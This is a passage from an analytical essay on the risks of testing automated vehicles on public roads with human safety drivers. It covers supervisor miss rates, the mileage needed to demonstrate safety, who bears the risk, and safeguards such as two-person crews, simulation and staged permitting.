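Even honest answers would not give a miss rate, because the share of owners who sleep while the automation drives does not show how long they sleep. Suppose that 1% of owners do sleep, and that all owners use the automation equally. If each of that 1% sleeps for one minute in every ten hours of automated driving, the driver is asleep for one in 60,000 minutes across all owners. If each sleeps for a tenth of the time, the figure is one in 1,000. The survey result would be the same in both cases, although the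 second group would miss 60 times as many needed interventions through sleep.

Many supervisors also don't know that they missed anything. A driver who was looking at a phone while the car ran a red light may never find out. People can't reliably report confusion about the automation either, because a driver who wrongly believes it is on will sincerely claim to know its status. Some of the Tesla drivers who apparently switched off Autosteer by accident before crashing might have said a day earlier that they always knew which mode the car was in.

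Owners' accounts are compatible with the camera recordings, because someone who monitors the car "most of the time" can still look away for several seconds at a time, as the glance studies found. But when an account conflicts with a recording, as happened over the Tempe driver's use of the tablet, the recording is usually more reliable.

Interviews are most informative when researchers already know that an intervention was late or missing. Victor and his colleagues had watched the Volvo drivers hit the obstacle, so they could ask them why. Companies could do the same with test drivers by finding close calls in the recordings, playing them back soon after the shift and asking what the driver had expected the car to do. Drivers would probably answer more frankly if doing so did not put their jobs at risk.

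## Why collecting more data by public road testing is risky

A developer could learn how often its supervisors fail by putting more test vehicles on public roads and counting missed interventions, but every miss would happen in traffic, near people who have no part in the test. As the automation improves, the developer also needs more miles to collect the same amount of data, and supervisors may become less reliable over the same period.

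### How better automation can raise the risk

In the model of Koopman and Osyk, needed interventions per mile ($f$) multiplied by the miss rate ($m$) give the unmitigated failures per mile ($u$), the ones that get past both the automation and the supervisor. The miss rate itself depends on the failure rate, because people find it hard to stay ready for something that seldom happens:

$$u = f \times m(f)$$

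If better software halves $f$, the risk still goes up if $m$ more than doubles.

Koopman and Osyk divide the automation's development into five regions:

| Region | The automation | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails often and dangerously | Should end the test, because the vehicle does not belong on a public road |
| 2 | Fails fairly often but mostly works | Stays alert, but may respond badly or get tired |
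| 3 | Fails infrequently | Loses focus and may respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Fails very rarely and usually detects its own failures | Can cope while fairly disengaged, if warnings come early enough |
| 5 | Essentially never fails | Is there in case "never" turns out to be wrong |

They expect region 3 to be the most dangerous, because the automation still fails often enough to hurt people but too rarely to keep supervisors alert. They drew two curves, one for supervisors who stay fairly effective as failures get rarer and one for supervisors who don't. On the second curve, the test vehicle is for a time more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver. Both curves are hypothetical, and no public data were adequate for drawing real ones.

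Some made-up numbers show how the risk could fall, rise and fall again:

| Needed interventions | Share missed | Unmitigated failures |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 1 in 5,000 | One per 500,000 miles |
| One per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | One per million miles |
| One per 20,000 miles | 1 in 20 | One per 400,000 miles |
| One per 2 million miles | 1 in 2 | One per 4 million miles |

When the software improves from needing one intervention per 1,000 miles to one per 20,000, the risk to the public becomes 2.5 times as high because supervisors miss a larger share of failures. To keep the risk at one unmitigated failure per million miles, they could miss no more than 1 in 50. Once the car needs help only every 2 million miles, the risk stays below that level even if the supervisor misses every failure.

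Several findings fit the direction of this effect. Test drivers in California's early filings reacted more slowly as they accumulated miles, and Volvo's participants hit an obstacle after half an hour of almost faultless automation. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) also expect better software to weaken drivers' ability to take over when needed, because it changes their trust and awareness. But no public study seems to have measured the same supervisors' miss rate at two realistic failure rates. The steepness of the curve is therefore a guess, and it determines whether region 3 is more dangerous than region 2.

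A large enough improvement in software probably makes testing safer. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, compares a car that needed help every 13 miles, reportedly Uber's figure, with one that needed it every 80,000 miles, a figure Google's project once reported. If supervisors in the better car missed half of the needed interventions, they would let through one failure per 160,000 miles. To match that, supervisors in the worse car could miss no more than 1 in 12,300.

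Koopman and Osyk want developers to justify their road tests with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It should show that supervisors are alert enough to respond in time, that they respond adequately, and that the automation's failures are compatible with human supervision. A low failure rate alone does not meet the last condition. Koopman and Osyk also advise developers to supervise more strictly as the software matures, whereas Uber cut its crews from two people to one before the Tempe crash.

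### What it would cost to measure the miss rate

A developer whose car needs help once every 20,000 miles would have to test for about 60 million miles to show that supervisors miss no more than 1 in 1,000 needed interventions. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000 needed interventions without a miss. All the companies testing in California together drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, so at that rate they would need more than six years to drive 60 million. If supervisors actually miss 1 in 20 needed interventions, the 60 million miles would include about 150 failures that they didn't mitigate.

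Many of the 150 failures would do no damage. By Templeton's rough figures, human drivers have one crash reported to police every 500,000 miles and one death every 80 million miles, so about one reported crash in 160 is fatal. If all 150 failures led to crashes of average severity, about one would kill someone. The true toll could be higher, because a supervisor who never notices a hazard doesn't brake for it.

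A careful developer would stop much earlier. If supervisors miss 1 in 20 needed interventions, the first miss would come after 20 of them on average, or 400,000 miles, and the chance of getting through 60 without a miss is about 5%. But the developer can stop then only if it recognizes the miss. If one miss in ten causes a collision and the developer counts only collisions, it would drive 4 million miles and have ten misses, on average, before it had any sign of a problem.

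Good supervisors would also have trouble passing this test. They would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 13,400 to have an 80% chance of no misses in 3,000 needed interventions. That is far lower than the rate the developer is trying to show.

Measuring earlier in development takes far fewer miles. If the car needs help every 1,000 miles, it will need about 3,000 interventions in 3 million miles, and supervisors who miss 1 in 1,000 would miss about three. But the result would apply to supervisors of a car that often needs help. It would be weak evidence of how well the same people supervise a year later, when the software is better and they have got used to it.

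### How many miles it takes to show that a vehicle is safe

Developers also test on roads to find out whether the vehicle is safe, which takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles fully autonomous vehicles would have to drive to be compared with human drivers. They used US figures for 2013:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
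|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for humans, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

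The larger figures also imply many deaths. The precision of an estimate depends on how many events researchers observe, so estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would kill about 99 people in the 11 billion miles needed to demonstrate it. Human drivers would kill about 124 over the same distance, so those miles could still be worth driving. But developers can't complete them before release.

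Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet of 100 vehicles would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, objects that a fleet of 100 is arbitrarily small. With 100,000 vehicles, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years. The criticism is fair, but driving those miles sooner does not change the expected number of deaths.

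Companies have since come closer to the smallest mileage figure for deaths. Waymo reported 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles in 2024, according to IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a 2024 US death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the minimum distance without a death would be 250 million miles, which would take Waymo a little over six years at its 2024 pace in those three cities. Waymo's driverless miles provide no data on human supervisors, because no test driver is in the car.

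Later statistical work shows that the required mileage depends heavily on what a developer can establish before the road test. Zhao and colleagues start from a level of confidence, $\theta$, that the vehicle already meets an ambitious target $\epsilon$ for deaths per mile. They then assume the worst about the remaining possibilities. If nobody dies in the test, the miles needed to claim with confidence $c$ that the true rate is below $p$ are approximately

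$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Suppose $p$ is the human death rate, the target is a rate 100 times lower, and the required confidence is 95%. A developer that starts out 90% confident of meeting the target needs 69 million test miles. One that starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The initial confidence could come from simulation, or from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car. If the developer is overconfident at the start, it will test for too few miles.

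We can apply the same formula to supervisors. Suppose the target is a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 and the claim is 1 in 1,000. If we start out 90% confident that supervisors meet the target, about 755 needed interventions without a miss would be enough to support the claim. At one needed intervention per 20,000 miles, that is 15 million miles. If we start out 10% confident, it would take about 5,200 interventions, or 104 million miles. Volvo's trained drivers hit a garbage bag they were looking at, so it is hard to see what would justify starting at 90%.

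Software updates complicate this further, because the test may end on a different version from the one it began with. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the method so that evidence about an old version can count towards a new one if developers can justify their beliefs about how the two failure rates are related. For a driverless car, a developer might reasonably argue that an update did not make the car less safe. That argument is harder to make with a supervisor on board, because an update could reduce the number of failures and still make the car and supervisor together more dangerous.

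### Who bears the risk

Developers get most of the direct benefit of a road test, but the people around the vehicle share the danger. Test drivers have at least accepted the job and can refuse a shift, and owners choose to switch the automation on. But pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars usually don't know a test is under way. Templeton, who defends road testing, concedes that it puts the public at risk.

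Critics often compare road tests with medical trials. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who finds it odd that testing continues when a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. The comparison is imperfect, because ordinary driving also kills people who did not consent to it, and deaths in road tests should be judged relative to the miles driven. It is more persuasive on consent, since patients normally agree to take part in a drug trial, while people who share the road with a test vehicle usually have not agreed to the test.

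A fleet can also reduce total deaths while making the roads more dangerous for particular people. By Templeton's rough figures, human drivers cause about 12.5 deaths per billion miles, fewer than two of them pedestrians. An automated fleet with 10 deaths per billion miles, five of them pedestrians, would be safer overall but about three times as deadly to pedestrians. For this reason, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues against judging vehicles by total deaths alone. It cites a 2022 report by the UK's Law Commission that recommends against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

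Federal rules offer bystanders little protection before a test begins. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that an automated vehicle could meet every federal safety regulation and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". Koopman (2023) told Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at other road users' expense. For instance, the developer pays a second crew member's wage on every shift, but much of the benefit goes to other people on the road.

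California requires some of this exposure. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a developer must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy them commercially. For heavy vehicles, each phase is 500,000 miles. Developers must also prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

Requiring a supervised phase is sensible, because going straight to driverless testing would usually be worse. But a 50,000-mile phase can reveal only large problems. If an intervention is needed once every 1,000 miles, the phase would include about 50, and if none were missed, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 6%. If one is needed every 20,000 miles, the phase would include two or three, which would provide almost no evidence about the miss rate.

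Raising the minimum test mileage would not help much. Showing that a vehicle matches the human rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. A rule based on that standard would require each new developer to drive 32 times as many test miles on public roads, and those miles would still provide little evidence about deaths.

### What safeguards can do

MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organisation, concluded that human drivers cannot provide a reliable backup for automated vehicles. That goes further than the evidence, which shows that supervisors sometimes fail but not how often they fail in ordinary testing. The evidence is still a good reason not to treat a test driver as a sufficient safeguard.

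SAE's guidance on road testing, J3018, covers test drivers' skills and test procedures. Its advice is plausible, but there seems to be no public comparison of miss rates between developers who follow it and those who don't. Companies' accounts of their own procedures don't provide that evidence either. Kodiak AI, which develops self-driving trucks, describes safety drivers inspecting the truck and its sensors before each trip and at every stop. Inspections should catch a loose sensor mount, but they can't show whether the driver will notice when working software misjudges a hazard.

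In a two-person crew, an arrangement that Google pioneered, one person watches the road and the other mostly watches the software. According to Templeton, the second person also makes the work less boring and can keep watch while the driver briefly looks away. The benefit depends on how often the second person catches what the first one misses. If drivers miss 1 in 20 problems and their colleagues catch half of those in time, the miss rate falls to 1 in 40. If each person missed 1 in 20 independently, the rate would fall to 1 in 400, but their misses are probably related, because two people who have watched the same car drive well for months probably trust it for the same reasons. The second person also has to shout a warning and wait for the driver to react.

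In the earlier example, where a 20-fold improvement in the software makes testing more dangerous, the second person would have to catch 60% of the driver's misses to bring the risk back to one failure per million miles. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what share a second person catches.

There is more evidence about driver monitoring, and it is mixed. A better monitoring camera would not have helped the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it. Monitoring is more useful against long periods of distraction, like the one before the Tempe crash, if someone acts on the alerts.

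Templeton suggests that the car could also help the driver understand what it is doing, for instance by making a sound whenever it ignores something its sensors have detected. This addresses misplaced trust more directly than a gaze camera does. But drivers would learn to disregard the sound if it often gave false alarms, and if it were reliable, they might start looking away until they heard it.

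Developers can remove many failures on closed tracks and in simulators before testing a car on public roads. Waymo (2020) reported more than 15 billion simulated miles alongside more than 20 million on public roads. The results of simulated tests depend on how realistic the simulation is. Templeton (2018) considered radar almost impossible to simulate and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, close to impossible to simulate perfectly. Developers may have reduced the problem since then.

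If Koopman and Osyk are right, this preparation removes the frequent, obvious failures that would keep a supervisor alert, so the car may already be in region 3 when it reaches public roads. Templeton similarly argues that more off-road testing might not make supervised driving safer. The preparation is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer failures, but a developer that has done a lot of it needs stricter supervision on the road.

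In shadow driving, a person drives a car with the full set of sensors while the software runs without controlling it, and the developer compares the software's decisions with the person's. The danger to the public is roughly that of ordinary driving. But if the software would have steered or braked differently, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Some differences are harmless, because two drivers can handle the same junction differently and both be safe. Shadow driving can help find failures, but it can't measure a supervisor's miss rate, because the person is driving, not supervising.

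Moving the test driver out of the vehicle would add problems. A remote supervisor sees and hears less than someone in the car, and may lose the connection. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 6 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. Alerts from the car could replace constant watching only if the car detects every dangerous situation, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish.

### The case for testing on public roads

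The basic argument for supervised testing is that two imperfect drivers can be safer than one. Templeton expects the errors of the car and the test driver to be reasonably independent, so they should seldom fail at the same time. He thinks their errors might even offset each other, because complex traffic is harder for the software to handle but makes people pay attention. He argues that if the two together crash no more often than an average driver, a test car puts the public at no more risk than a pizza delivery does.

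The offset depends on where the failures happen. Suppose a driver is inattentive 1% of the time on busy roads and 10% on quiet ones. If 90% of the software's failures happen on busy roads, the driver will be inattentive for 1.9% of them. If 90% happen on quiet roads, the figure is 9.1%. The Tempe driver was on a quiet road at night.

Templeton also concedes that supervisors get complacent as the car improves. On any particular day, a test driver's lapses may still be unrelated to when the software fails, even if they become more common over a year in which the car drives well. His claim and Koopman and Osyk's therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both depend on how reliable supervisors are in the later stages of testing.

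Templeton also makes a helpful comparison with teenage drivers. Society lets unskilled teenagers practise on public roads with an instructor, even though this mostly improves one driver at a time, whereas testing one car can improve the whole fleet. But he acknowledges that a developer with billions of dollars can afford precautions that a family can't.

Delaying the introduction of autonomous vehicles also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, which found that introducing the vehicles when they are slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo and so have an interest in faster adoption, make a similar argument using airbags. They cite an estimate that airbags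 had caused 320 deaths by the start of 2009, while the US government credits frontal airbags with saving 50,457 lives through 2017.

The RAND result applies to vehicles that are already safer than human drivers, which a prototype may not be. It supports road testing only to the extent that testing brings safer vehicles sooner. That benefit could be large. If vehicles 20% safer than average covered 1% of US miles, they would prevent about 79 deaths a year at the 2024 rate, while the 150 unmitigated failures in the earlier example might cause about one death in total.

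Given these numbers, refusing all road testing would be a mistake, but they don't justify careless testing. Adding a second crew member or reviewing the video daily need not delay the technology much, if at all, so the lives that automation may eventually save are no reason to skip these precautions.

Test fleets have so far driven too few miles to show whether they are safer than human drivers. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million autonomous miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. Two injury crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate of about 19 to 556 per 100 million miles, which could be much lower or much higher than the rate for human drivers. Even after 20 million miles without a death, the upper bound on a fleet's death rate would be about 14 times the human rate.

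The Tempe crash is similarly hard to interpret as a statistic. If all test fleets together had driven 20 million miles by then, the chance of at least one death at the human death rate would have been about 20%, so the crash would not have been very surprising. At Templeton's rate of one pedestrian death every 600 million miles, the chance of at least one pedestrian death would have been only about 3%. The second comparison exaggerates the developers' risk because pedestrian deaths were chosen as the category after the crash. The NTSB's findings about Uber's oversight are much better evidence that the testing was unsafe than either calculation.

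### Ways to learn more at lower risk

The main alternatives differ in what they can measure and whom they endanger:

| Method | What it can measure | Added danger to the public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing recordings of past driving | Needed and missed interventions | None | Slow, and companies hold the data |
| Surprise obstacles on a closed course | Missed interventions | None | Drivers may come to expect them |
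| Simulation | The automation's failures | None | May not match real sensors or traffic |
| Shadow driving | Some of the automation's failures | Similar to ordinary driving | No supervisor to study |
| More supervised road miles | Needed and missed interventions, with full review | Grows with mileage | Costly when failures are rare |

Reviewing existing recordings looks like the best place to start, because the public has already borne the risk. If the cars tested in California need help once every 20,000 miles, they would need it about 450 times in a year's 9 million miles. If supervisors missed 1 in 20 of those cases, reviewers would find about 22 misses. If reviewers found none, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 0.7%. This works only if developers kept the video from all those miles.

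Owners drive far more than test fleets do. If a tenth of the 2.4 million vehicles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving used it for 20 miles a day, they would cover 60 million miles in less than two weeks. If the owners agreed, Tesla could review a random sample of that driving for missed interventions. This would get more information from a risk that people are already taking, though it would not make the driving safer.

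Closed courses are a better place than public roads to study test drivers, whom the obstacle experiments left out. Placing one surprise obstacle in each of 3,000 eight-hour shifts would take 24,000 hours and cost about $700,000 at $29 an hour, one of the advertised wages. Driving 60 million road miles at 25 miles per hour would take 2.4 million hours and cost about $70 million at the same wage. On a closed course, however, a developer with 200 test drivers would have to surprise each of them 15 times, and they would soon be looking for obstacles. A more realistic aim is to bound the miss rate at 1%, which takes only 300 surprises, or one or two per driver.

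Developers can't answer every question this way, because real traffic produces situations that nobody thought to stage. For the remaining questions, they can limit the possible harm of road testing, for example by driving slowly. A car at 25 miles per hour has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45, and the supervisor has more time to react. The California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, so the state could start with strict limits and relax them as evidence accumulates.

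*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, also by Templeton, describes a staged plan of this kind. Developers move from test tracks to supervised road tests, while also using simulation, and then release the cars to customers and track them closely. If accidents are too common, they limit where the cars operate and return to supervised driving until they fix the problem. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), would similarly let regulators send a company back to an earlier stage.

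Returning a withdrawn car to supervised driving provides less protection than it seems to. A car that has already reached customers probably rarely fails, so its supervisors would be watching for rare errors, as in region 3. Before relying on the supervisors, the developer should test them on a closed course with the kind of failure that led to the car's withdrawal.
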